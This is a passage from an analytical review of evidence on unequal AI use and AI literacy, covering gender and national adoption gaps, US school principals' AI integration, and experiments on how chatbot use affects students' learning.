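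Italian women who used chatbots used them less often than men for five of six purposes, all except creating content. But work or study made up a larger share of women's use, 60 per cent against 52 per cent for men. By the usual standard, which treats work and study as the valuable uses, Italian women use AI less but more purposefully.

Training also raised women's ratings of their own AI literacy less than men's. Women may have learned less, but Savoldi and colleagues point to earlier research in which women rated their own technical ability lower than men rated theirs, even when performance did not differ. A gender gap in self-rated AI literacy may therefore partly reflect a difference in modesty rather than understanding.

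*Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026), which uses survey answers from 2023 and 2024, considers worry about AI's effects on other people as a further explanation for why women use AI less. It again measured digital literacy by asking people whether they could explain what AI is. If worry keeps some women from using AI, lessons on prompting would not address that worry, because these women may already understand AI and dislike what it does.

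### Rich and poor countries

The newest country-level figures come from Microsoft, which uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The estimates are probably least certain for countries where most people go online by phone, and they do not measure how well people understand AI.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
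|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The figures for 2025 are from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025: A Widening Digital Divide* (2026), and those for early 2026 are from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the latest figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others. The gap in percentage points has grown with every release, but the ratio has hardly changed because use in the South is growing at almost the same proportional rate as in the North. The word "widening" in the first report's title is therefore accurate only for the gap in percentage points.

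Income only partly explains differences in AI adoption. The United States ranks 21st at 33.0 per cent, far behind Singapore at 64.3 per cent. Nam (2026) reports in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* that South Korea reached 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, up 3.5 points in three months. Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages.

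*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed anonymised conversations with a free chatbot from different countries, so it did not rely on people's own reports of how they used AI. In countries where AI models handled the main local language badly, an unusually large share of the conversations were in English. A pupil in such a country needs good English before any lesson on prompting can help her much.

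The same data show the opposite of the class pattern in Britain and the United States. Schooling was the most common use in most countries and was especially dominant in the poorest, while leisure use rose with national income. This is plausibly because the first chatbot users in a poor country are disproportionately students with good English and an internet connection. If so, the data describe a small educated group and show very little about the majority who had yet to try a chatbot.

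### Do the gaps close over time?

Almost every technology reaches richer and better-educated people first, so a gap in 2025 could be temporary. Researchers on the digital divide call it normalisation when late starters catch up as a technology becomes ordinary, and stratification when everybody uses more of it but the same groups stay ahead. A single survey is not enough to determine which is happening.

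*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing data from Comscore, a company that tracks what households do online, and finds that the gap in use between high-income and low-income households was, if anything, increasing. So was the gap between young and old households. This looks more like stratification, but ChatGPT was only about two years old at the end of 2024, when the study compared how much browsing time households spent on it. Gaps normally grow in the early years, when one group has started and the other has not. The records also don't show who in the household opened ChatGPT or whether they believed what they read.

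A fairer test would compare generative AI with an older technology when each had the same number of users. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) attempts this for 16 European countries. Its literature search found no earlier study that made this comparison, but the search terms were not recorded, so one may exist. One study it reviews found that the gender gap in generative AI was smaller than in earlier waves of technology, and that education strongly predicted use.

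Hardly any of the evidence follows the same people over time. Pew, Bassignana and colleagues, and Savoldi and colleagues each questioned their participants once, although the Italian team has published its data so that others can repeat the survey. Microsoft's figures measure whole countries at successive dates. The browsing records that Ma and colleagues analysed do follow individuals, but they cover only the first six months of ChatGPT and show only what people clicked.

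The evidence therefore supports Step 3 well for AI use among adults, which differs by education, income and age. Step 3 does not hold for American teenagers' schoolwork, where the poorest report the most help from AI. For understanding, the evidence is mainly about who recognises AI in everyday products and how people rate their own understanding. None of these researchers tested who notices a mistake in a chatbot's answer.

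## Do schools prepare their students equally?

Step 4 of the argument is that schools can teach understanding and judgement of AI to the students who lack them. This can narrow a gap only if the schools that teach the most disadvantaged students do it at least as well as other schools. The most detailed evidence on whether they can comes from *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), which asked US school principals what their schools had done to support AI use.

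### A survey of 1,254 principals

The economists Campos and Singleton emailed the principals of more than 70,000 public and private schools between December 2025 and February 2026. Only 1,254 replied, fewer than 2 per cent. Principals who are keen on AI are probably more willing to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about it, so the replies could make schools look better prepared than they are.

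To correct for this, the economists gave more weight to principals from types of school that seldom replied, until the sample resembled American schools in poverty, local income and racial make-up. They also offered some principals, chosen at random, a guaranteed payment of $5, $10 or $20, which raised the response rate from 1.3 per cent to between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent. If reluctant principals ran very different schools, the results should have shifted as the money drew more of them in. The gaps between types of school stayed about the same, which is some reassurance. But the payments added only about one principal for every 200 invited, and more than 98 per cent did not reply even when offered money.

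### Adoption and integration

A school has adopted AI when its teachers or students use it. It has integrated AI to the extent that it supports and directs that use with policies, training, guidance and tools. Campos and Singleton use a simple model to explain why a school might adopt AI without integrating it. Adoption brings a benefit Λ that nobody has to organise, as when a teacher has a chatbot draft a worksheet. Integrating AI to a level I brings a further benefit B(I) and a cost C(I), much of it in staff time, so the value to the school is V = Λ + B(I) − C(I). AI use spreads if Λ is positive, but the school leaves I at zero if the first hour of training seems to cost more than it brings.

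Another assumption of the model is that better AI makes integration more valuable. If so, small differences in support between schools will matter more as AI improves, just as the gap between Amira and Ben grew when their school bought a better chatbot. The evidence for this assumption is weak. Principals of more integrated schools were more likely to believe that AI had already improved learning there, but people enthusiastic about AI would tend to believe that anyway.

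Teachers have adopted generative AI much faster than schools have integrated it. Principals reported that teachers were using it in 6 per cent of schools in June 2022, about 20 per cent in June 2023 and 90 per cent in June 2025. By June 2025, 64 per cent of schools had given staff some training in AI. At the time of the survey, 58 per cent of principals said their school had no written policy on generative AI, and 76 per cent said it had no licence for AI tutoring software. The early figures rely on principals' memory, and 6 per cent looks high for a date five months before ChatGPT came out. The 90 per cent could include schools where only a handful of teachers used generative AI.

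Few schools prohibit AI. Forty-eight per cent of the principals said their school encouraged students to use it within clear rules, and 46 per cent said their school discouraged its use without banning it. The principals thought students used AI mostly for homework and essays, where teachers can guide them least.

### Which schools offer more support?

To compare schools, Campos and Singleton combined seven components into an index of AI integration.

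| Component | What raises a school's score |
|---|---|
| Policy | A written policy on generative AI, with a higher score if it covers several topics |
| Student use | The school encourages it, with clear rules |
| Teacher use | Teachers were already using AI in earlier years |
| Principal's own use | The principal uses AI for more administrative tasks |
| Plans | The principal expects AI to be part of most lessons within three years |
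| Tutoring | The school has a licence for AI tutoring software |
| Training | Staff have had training in AI, with a higher score for stronger training |

They put the components on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result so that the average school scores 0 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 1.

The index measures support for using AI. It does not measure whether students learn how AI works or how to check its output, or whether they learn anything else better. Two of its components, teachers' use and the principal's own use, measure adoption rather than support, but the gaps remained when the economists rebuilt the index from only policies, tutoring licences and training. A bigger problem is that a school scores lower if it discourages students from using AI, even if its teachers have good reasons.

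Schools with more disadvantaged students score slightly lower. An increase of 1 standard deviation (SD) in disadvantage goes with a score 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower, depending on whether the economists measure disadvantage by subsidised lunches, test scores or local income. If scores follow a bell curve, a school 0.1 SD below the average outranks 46 per cent of schools. Disadvantage accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores, so two equally disadvantaged schools can score very differently. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because one principal's answers are a rough measure of a school, and random errors make a gap measured in SDs look smaller.

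The gaps between types of school are wider. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, score 0.23 to 0.33 SD below traditional public schools, and private schools score 0.39 to 0.44 SD below. The sample included only 87 charter schools, so the charter gap could be close to zero or much larger than the estimate. The private-school gap seems to conflict with the idea that advantaged students are better prepared, since private-school families are richer on average. Campos and Singleton acknowledge that these schools may have different priorities. A private school with small classes and cautious teachers might prepare its students well and still score low on this index.

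### Why more support need not mean a smaller gap

Schools scored about 0.5 SD higher if the principal believed AI had improved learning there, and about 0.2 SD higher if the principal credited enthusiastic teachers with getting AI started. The 13 per cent of schools that had spent federal pandemic-relief money on AI scored about 0.25 SD higher. But when Campos and Singleton compared schools that were alike in these respects, the gaps hardly changed.

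A factor's contribution to the gap between richer and poorer schools is its effect multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. If an enthusiastic teacher adds 0.2 SD and half the schools in each group have one, the contribution is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If every school then found such a teacher, both groups would rise by 0.1 SD and the gap would stay the same. If instead 70 per cent of richer schools and 30 per cent of poorer ones had such a teacher, the contribution would be 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 SD, about as large as the whole gap in the survey.

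Dylan Walsh concludes in *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) that educating principals or freeing up budgets may raise AI integration without closing the gap. That follows for measures that reach every school equally, but a government could still narrow the gap by paying for training only in poorer schools, if the training worked. The survey can't show that it would, because a principal's belief in AI may come from seeing a well-supported school use it, rather than lead to that use.

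Only the size of the school district explained much of the disadvantage gap. Controlling for district size cut the gap among traditional public schools by roughly a third, from about 0.11 SD to 0.07 SD, and also controlling for spending per pupil made little further difference. A large district can write one policy for a hundred schools, and software companies have more reason to approach it. But in *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, Gonzalez, who teaches in a low-income school near Chicago, argues that the size of the city's school system makes it harder for poor schools there to get AI tools. Both could be right, since Chicago's system is among the largest in the country and the benefits of size may end well below that scale.

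### Are teachers ready?

In many other countries, fewer teachers have used AI than the American figures might suggest. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, based on a 2024 survey of teachers, reports that on average about one in three teachers across its members had used AI in their work. The share was about 75 per cent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and under 20 per cent in France and Japan.

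About 38 per cent of teachers had received training in AI, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the same survey by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. Among teachers who did not use AI, 75 per cent said they lacked the knowledge and skills, 48 per cent thought teachers should not use it at all, and only 12 per cent said their school forbade it. According to OECD figures, 37 per cent of non-users also said their school lacked the infrastructure. Education International infers that many non-users would like to use AI but don't know how. This is probably true of many, but since 75 and 48 per cent add up to 123, at least 23 per cent of non-users must have both lacked the skills and opposed teachers using AI. Training alone may not change those teachers' minds.

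Countries where more teachers use AI also tend to have trained more of them in it, two researchers at the school network European Schoolnet told Euronews (2025). Training may encourage use, but governments may also offer training because teachers already use AI. In American schools, teachers' use of AI came before the training.

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports results from the 2025 round of PISA, its test and survey of 15-year-olds. Socio-economically advantaged students more often reported learning at school how to assess the quality of information that AI produces. This is the most direct evidence that schools teach this skill unequally, since training figures do not show whether students learn it. However, the survey depends on what students notice and remember, and a student who hears about AI at home may be quicker to recognise a lesson about it.

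In most countries, principals of more advantaged schools rated their schools as better prepared for digital teaching. Average preparedness had fallen since 2022, and the OECD suggests that generative AI may be one reason. A shortage of computers is probably not the cause, because schools in OECD countries now have about nine for every ten students, up from six in 2012. Teachers' skill at building digital devices into lessons declined in more countries than any other measure of preparedness did.

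The World Bank found that training in AI was uneven in three countries. In one of them, Bulgaria, more than 70 per cent of teachers know about AI tools and around half have tried them. Students' digital and AI skills vary widely between urban and rural areas across the three countries. Unlike students in many small countries, Bulgarian students have a language model built for their own language, so they need less English to use AI.

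### City and countryside in China

In *Revisiting Techno-Optimism*, Liu and Zhang (2025) argue that the differences between schools start with equipment. They observed lessons at three Chinese primary schools in 2024 and interviewed 15 pupils, five parents and five teachers. At the school in Shenzhen, a rich southern city, pupils learned programming and robotics in a dedicated AI laboratory and visited technology companies. The suburban school in Anqing had a computer room but no separate AI course, so teachers fitted a few basics into IT lessons. In rural Shangluo, a pupil described crowding round one old computer with classmates, and a parent said the teacher sometimes told children to study AI alone on a smartphone for homework.

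The study cannot show how typical these schools are, because it uses a single school to represent each type of place. One Shenzhen pupil's family earned at least $750,000 a year. The paper lists one teacher as working in Shangluo but quotes her as a teacher at the Shenzhen school, so individual quotations need some caution. Liu and Zhang mostly describe robotics and programming, which teach how AI works. A rural school without robots could still teach pupils to check a chatbot's answer, if its teachers knew how.

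Large surveys suggest a narrower gap. *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (Zou, 2026) reports that urban and rural teachers differed by less than 5 percentage points on 13 indicators in an assessment of 530,000 teachers. Region seems to matter more. Over 90 per cent of teachers in eastern China had a positive attitude to AI, compared with just over 70 per cent in the centre and west.

The differences in pupils' habits are more worrying. In a survey of more than 8,500 pupils, described in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026), rural pupils were more likely to have AI complete their homework and less likely to use it creatively. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, blames both absent parents and rural teachers' lower AI literacy. If absent parents are the main cause, training teachers better would solve only part of the problem. Some of the differences were small.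 For example, 22.8 per cent of rural pupils wanted to rely on AI for thinking, compared with 20.5 per cent of all pupils.

### Where textbooks are missing

Some teachers think AI clearly benefits poor pupils. *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* reports interviews with ten teachers each in the United States, South Africa and Taiwan. South African teachers whose schools were short of textbooks encouraged pupils to get explanations and practice material from AI. One called the official textbook's content "the bare minimum". A rural teacher reported better exam answers after pupils had done assignments with AI.

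These teachers thought that relying heavily on AI was still better than having no material. A pupil with nothing else to practise from loses less by over-relying on AI, but she also has less to check its answers against. Another South African teacher has her class compare AI answers with the prescribed textbook, which pupils can't do without the book.

Access remains a problem too. Power or internet failures forced the researchers to reschedule or cancel six interviews in South Africa. An American teacher whose school gives every student a laptop said that some students had no internet at home. Support for teachers was also uneven. A well-resourced South African school held weekly training sessions, while a new teacher in Taiwan had no example to follow. The researchers recruited only teachers who already taught about generative AI and were interested in inequality, so the interviews probably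 show what committed teachers can do rather than what most students get.

### What students find at university

Differences between schools carry over into universities. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Of these students, 51 per cent said they had used generative AI at school and 33 per cent said they had not. Men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have done so. Stephenson and Armstrong want universities to train every new student so that the third without this experience don't start behind. Some of that third may have used chatbots at home, since the question was only about school.

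At university, 95 per cent of students used AI, but only 48 per cent felt that teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their future careers. Anyogu and McEvoy, in *Ensuring AI literacy for all*, describe this as a 47-point gap between using AI and getting help to use it well. That overstates the problem, because only 30 per cent of students disagreed that staff were helping them, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Support still seems patchy, since answers to a separate question about help with AI literacy were similar. Arts and humanities students were the least likely to feel supported.

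Differences between universities can change quickly. At research-intensive Russell Group universities, 39 per cent of students felt their institution encouraged them to use AI, compared with 30 per cent at other universities founded before 1992. A year earlier, the Russell Group figure was 26 per cent, joint lowest in the survey. A gap in support one year may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap the next, in schools as well as universities.

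Anyogu and McEvoy argue that students learn how to use AI largely through informal contacts, such as a parent who uses it at work and talks about it over dinner. They cite a report by Wonkhe, a higher education website, in which students from private and grammar schools were nearly twice as likely as those from state schools and further-education colleges to say that AI helps them learn effectively. The finding fits their explanation, but the students were judging their own learning, and confident students may rate themselves more highly.

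## Does understanding AI change what a student gains from it?

Step 2 of the argument is that a student gains more from AI if she understands it and judges its output well. This is true only if how she uses AI affects how much she learns, and if understanding AI leads her to use it in ways that help her learn more. Experiments give fair support to the first condition. The evidence for the second is mostly correlational, and some of the correlations are in the opposite direction.

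### The way students use AI affects what they learn

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots in maths lessons with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Each of about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems and no AI.

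The classes differed only in how they practised. Some, chosen at random, used their textbook and notes. Others used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third group used a tutor built on the same model. The researchers had given this tutor the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and had told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils who had only books, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the book-only pupils. The tutor pupils did about as well as the book-only pupils, so the tutor had no measurable effect on what they learned.

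The plain chatbot might have harmed pupils' learning by misleading them or by sparing them the work. In the working paper, Bastani and colleagues report that the chatbot gave the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were in reasoning, though, and these made little difference to pupils' results on the matching exam question. The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?", and the researchers conclude that they were using the chatbot as a crutch. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so they are less likely to mislead pupils. But they may spare pupils more of the work, because a pupil who asks for the answer now usually gets the right one.

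This experiment complicates step 2. The tutor protected pupils regardless of what they knew about AI, which suggests that a school could buy a well-designed tool instead of teaching anyone how chatbots work. But pupils who have a guarded tutor at school can still use an ordinary chatbot at home. The tutor also both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so it is unclear which feature mattered. Withholding answers does not always help. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment with 199 American college students in which those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints.

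Plain chatbots can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the sessions, chosen at random, allowed AI, and about 70 per cent of the students in them used it. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and a week later took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

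Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). The later gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is still the better measure, because nobody broke the rules in the second session, whereas students allowed AI were more likely to break them on the first test. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD.

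A research assistant then read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61 per cent used it like a tutor, mostly to explain concepts. Another 9 per cent had it do the work for them, and 27 per cent did some of each. The table compares these groups, and the Turkish pupils, with students who had no AI. The Turkish figures are calculated from the marks in the working paper.

| Study and measure | How students used AI | Score with AI (SD) | Later score without AI (SD) |
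|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, maths | Plain chatbot | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, maths | Tutor that gave hints | +1.26 | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes, essay quality | As a tutor | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Contractor and Reyes, essay quality | Some of each | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Contractor and Reyes, essay quality | To write the essay | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later that advantage had disappeared. A teacher grading the first essays would have ranked the groups in almost the reverse order of how well they later did on their own.

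The last row is based on only six or seven students, 9 per cent of the roughly 70 who used AI. Students also chose how to use it, and those who let a chatbot write their essays may have cared less about the topic to begin with. None of the three later essay scores from Middlebury is clearly different from zero, although the drop among the students who delegated was too large to attribute easily to chance.

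Experiments that randomly steer students towards one use of AI or another are stronger evidence, because the students don't choose how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, students steered towards learning scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. Steering did not help in the other two. In one of these, written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam marks did not rise, so changing habits does not always improve learning.

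The time students spend also matters. The Middlebury students had 35 minutes whether or not they used AI, and little else to do in the laboratory, whereas students at home can finish early. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it. Those without it spent 5.8 hours and scored higher on a surprise test 45 days later. The review also covers an analysis of 3.2 million answers on an American maths platform. After ChatGPT came out, unsupervised older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering the pasteable type correctly fell by about a quarter relative to the graph type.

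### Do students who understand AI use it better?

The study closest to a direct test of step 2 comes from Texas A&M University. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some students, chosen at random, could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except chatbots. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent on the final exam and the others 48 per cent.

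Students gained more from ChatGPT if they had more of what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, which means writing clear prompts, checking and filtering the answers, and refining the request. The gain did not depend significantly on their grades or their scores on a test before the study. Beginners gained most of all if they were good at working with the chatbot, and much less if they were not.

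This supports a version of step 2 in which use and judgement matter more than understanding. The initial test partly measured understanding of AI, with questions on how language models work and what hallucinations are. Students who did well on it gained no more than the rest. But the test also measured how much students already knew about the topic they were about to study. Those who knew more had less left to learn, which could hide a real benefit from understanding the tool.

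The finding about skill has a more serious weakness because the paper contradicts itself on how the skill was measured. It lists AI interaction competence among the things students rated in a survey, but later says the researchers inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. A self-rating would be much weaker evidence than a test of prompting and checking. The researchers also could not assign the skill at random, so students who already prompt well may differ in other ways, such as patience or curiosity, that would help them learn from any source they could question.

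Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners in the ChatGPT group a list of topics to study in order. They averaged 45 per cent, against 38 per cent for beginners without the list, and the list most helped those who were worst at working with the chatbot. This evidence is weak because a difference of this size could fairly easily arise by chance. If the effect is real, a good syllabus could give weaker users some of the benefits that supporters of AI literacy hope their lessons will bring. Making beginners study for an extra hour a day had no effect.

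In *AI Literacy Over Tool Design*, Azimi (2026) followed 33 master's students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands through seven weeks of a data analysis course. Sixteen used an AI coach that gave explanations and up to 25 hints a session but wrote no code. The other 17 could use any AI tool. Azimi expected the coached students to learn more, but the two groups scored about the same on their assignments.

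Within the groups, the students who best understood how language models work wrote better prompts, used the tools more deliberately and got the highest marks. All of them had taught themselves this, since the course did not cover it. In both groups, students who set themselves a rule for using AI also did better. Some wrote their own solution first and used AI only to check it, and others worked out the logic and let AI handle the syntax. Many students said the most useful thing they had gained was awareness of their own reliance on AI, but this awareness did not by itself change how they worked.

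This fits step 2, but it is a correlation among 33 people, and Azimi reports no statistical tests because the groups were too small. The course also taught machine learning, so a student who had read up on language models in her own time was probably already ahead in the subject and keener on it, and might have come top without using AI. Azimi reports no separate test of how well students understood the models.

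The Delft study is too small to support its title's claim that literacy matters more than the design of the tool. With 16 students in one group and 17 in the other, a gap of up to about 0.7 SD could easily be chance. The harm from the plain chatbot in Turkey was about 0.2 SD, so the Delft study could have missed an effect several times as large. Some coached students also said they had looked at the screens of classmates with unrestricted AI, which would make the groups more alike.

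In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 students on 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. They measured "early reliance", the habit of asking a chatbot before thinking about a problem, searching or asking the teacher. They also measured "evaluation literacy", mostly by asking students how important it was to check AI's answers in various ways. Students with more early reliance reported more harm, such as stress, lower motivation and weaker critical thinking.

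Early reliance was more strongly associated with harm among students with higher evaluation literacy, the opposite of what a protective effect would produce. The association was undetectable at low evaluation literacy, clear at an average level, and nearly twice as strong at a high level as at the average level.

One explanation is that knowing how to check an answer doesn't help a student who has already skipped the thinking. Another is that students who care about checking are better at noticing harm. A student who accepts whatever the chatbot tells her may lose just as much critical thinking without realising or reporting it. The survey cannot separate these explanations because students rated both their own literacy and the harm, at a single point in time.

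The word "low" is also misleading here. The average score for evaluation literacy was 3.52 out of 4, and the "high" and "low" levels are one SD above and below that, at 4.01 and 3.03. Students at the "high" level gave the top answer to nearly every question, and even those at the "low" level thought that checking mattered. The survey therefore provides little evidence about students who see no point in checking, the group that AI literacy lessons most need to reach.

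Students may already know that some uses of AI are better than others. When Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students how AI affects learning, students said it depends on how one uses it in 55 per cent of the answers that could be classified. Of the students who named any effect on learning, 69 per cent named both a helpful and a harmful one. Some of these students had nevertheless let ChatGPT write their essay the week before. Contractor and Reyes explain this with incentives. If a student cares mainly about her mark and the chatbot can write a better essay than she can, letting it write hers is a sensible choice. On this account, a lesson on over-reliance would tell her something she already knows, and changing how her teacher awards marks might do more to change what she does.

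The same students were worse at judging how much AI helps. Those who had worked without it guessed that AI would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the measured gain. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the real figure. Using AI seems to have corrected the overestimate, at least after a test that showed students what they remembered. It did not in Turkey, where pupils with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned any less.

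### People who know less may want AI more

Understanding AI might also affect whether someone wants to use it at all. *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), published in the *Journal of Marketing*, reports in its abstract that people with lower AI literacy were typically more willing to use AI, both in data from several countries and in six further studies. This contradicts the usual assumption that people who know more about a technology are keener on it. The researchers measured AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, not through self-ratings.

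Longoni and the other two researchers attribute this to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI feel awe when it does something that seems to need a human, and that awe makes them want to use it. The link depends on the task, which fits that explanation, because a task that never seemed especially human inspires less awe. The researchers advise companies that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing.

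These results seem to conflict with the surveys of adults in Italy and the United States, where people with more education, or who felt better informed about AI, used it more. But people can have a reason to use a tool without being drawn to it. An office worker with a degree may find nothing magical about a chatbot and still use it every day because her job involves a lot of writing. People who feel well informed about AI also may not answer questions about it correctly.

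The finding could be good or bad news for schools. If the pupils who know least about AI are the most eager to hand over their work to it, lessons on how chatbots produce text might make them more careful. But the lessons might also put off a pupil who would have gained from a chatbot's patient explanation of fractions. Tully and colleagues measured consumers' willingness to use AI. They did not measure whether awe makes people check its output less, and the divide argument would require evidence on that.

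### Does AI help weaker students most?

Some evidence suggests that AI narrows gaps in performance, which counts against the argument for a new divide. Early workplace experiments, including the one with consultants that Mollick described in 2023, found that the weakest workers gained most.

Bastani and colleagues found the same levelling of marks in Turkey while pupils were practising with either chatbot. In the exam, however, the spread of marks was no different from that among pupils who had used only books. The second illustration, with Amira and Ben, shows the same pattern.

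Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain why assisted and unaided results diverge. A student can use AI as a tutor, so that every minute she spends reading teaches her more. Or she can have it write the essay, in which case her own work no longer improves her mark, so she does less of it and learns less. The effect on average learning depends on how many students use AI each way, while the gap between stronger and weaker students also depends on whether the weaker ones are those who delegate. Their study was too small to show whether they are.

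Researchers have since gone back to the workplace to see what people can do when the tool is gone. Contractor and Reyes summarise four such studies, and the results are mixed:

- Customer-support staff who had worked with AI showed signs of having learned from it.
- Adults with less education kept some of their gains in a later task without AI.
- A drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones.
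- Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test without it.

The result for adults with less education supports the leveller view. The result for lawyers is closer to the argument for a divide, because people with more expertise learned from the tool and beginners did not.

The evidence from schools and universities is also mixed. Walker and colleagues list a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, whose teachers used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 SD, and the pupils who were already better at maths gained more. In Taiwan, 770 high school students learned programming with an AI tutor. Students whose tutor chose each problem based on their performance did 0.15 SD better than those who got problems in a fixed order, and beginners and students at lower-ranked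 schools benefited most. In another trial, with university students in Germany and the Netherlands, access to ChatGPT did not change average learning, but students with little prior knowledge fell further behind.

So AI can widen or narrow gaps in unaided performance, probably depending largely on how the tool is designed. In the Taiwanese trial, the software decided what each student should work on next. A student using an ordinary chatbot has to decide that herself, which is harder if she does not yet know the subject. Her difficulty then comes as much from a lack of subject knowledge as from a lack of AI literacy, which is the objection to step 2 that follows from Toyama's argument.

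### How much weight can this research bear?

Many published reviews report that AI improves learning a great deal, but their estimates may be too high because studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-analyzed 67 of these reviews, pooling 1,840 results and correcting for this bias. The average effect fell to about a third of its former size, to 0.196 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.000 to 0.323.

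The effects also vary widely around the average. According to the same analysis, the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.521 to 1.908 SD, or from large harm to large benefit. The researchers found no features that reliably went with good results. The analysis covered older kinds of AI as well as chatbots, but results did not differ substantially between studies published before and after 2023.

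Reviews of generative AI alone give similar averages. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) plan to keep updating *LLAMA LIMA*, their review of chatbots in maths education. The first version, from January 2026, covered 15 studies and found an average benefit of 0.31 SD, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.58. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that tested students without AI afterwards and found an average benefit of 0.19 SD. A typical student with AI in these experiments learned a little more than one without it. But these averages combine very different tools, so a small average benefit can come from mixing helpful tools with harmful ones.

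The Stanford review applies a stricter standard of evidence. Walker and colleagues count 52 papers that can show cause and effect, about 3 per cent of the 1,686 in the collection at the end of June 2026. Forty-two of the 52 concern AI for students. The reviewers used a language model to screen the newer papers before people read them, and most papers in the collection have not been peer reviewed, so they may have missed some good studies.

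Their cautious conclusion about how students use AI agrees with the experiments at Middlebury and in Turkey. Students seem to learn more when AI helps them understand new material than when it produces work for them, but neither use improves learning consistently. Most of the newer studies took place at universities, and only five looked at pupils using AI in American schools. Hardly any followed students long enough to show whether a gain lasts.

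Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on inequality in either direction. Average effects in this field do not show which students gained, so they cannot supply that evidence. Of the experiments described here, only Anand and Idan's tested whether a student's gain depended on her skill with AI, and all of its students attended one university.

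## What did earlier efforts to teach computer literacy achieve?

Schools have tried before to teach every pupil to understand a new kind of machine. In the 1970s and 1980s, advocates of "computer literacy" argued that pupils would soon need it to be considered educated, and some also claimed that learning to program would make them better thinkers. Researchers have had decades to test these claims, but only a few years to study chatbots.

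Advocates of computer literacy disagreed about what pupils should learn. Some wanted them to program, so that they would understand the machine and could make it do new things. Others wanted them to learn to use ready-made applications, such as word processors, well. People designing AI literacy programmes today face a similar choice.

### Programming or applications?

In the early 1970s, many educators saw the computer as a tutor that would deliver lessons and drills. Luehrmann (1972), in *Should the Computer Teach the Student, or Vice-Versa?*, argued that the student should teach the computer instead. He told a parable about a society that has just invented writing, where educators want to use it to improve their lessons but do not think of teaching everyone to read and write. He asked how much longer people would consider a "computer illiterate" educated.

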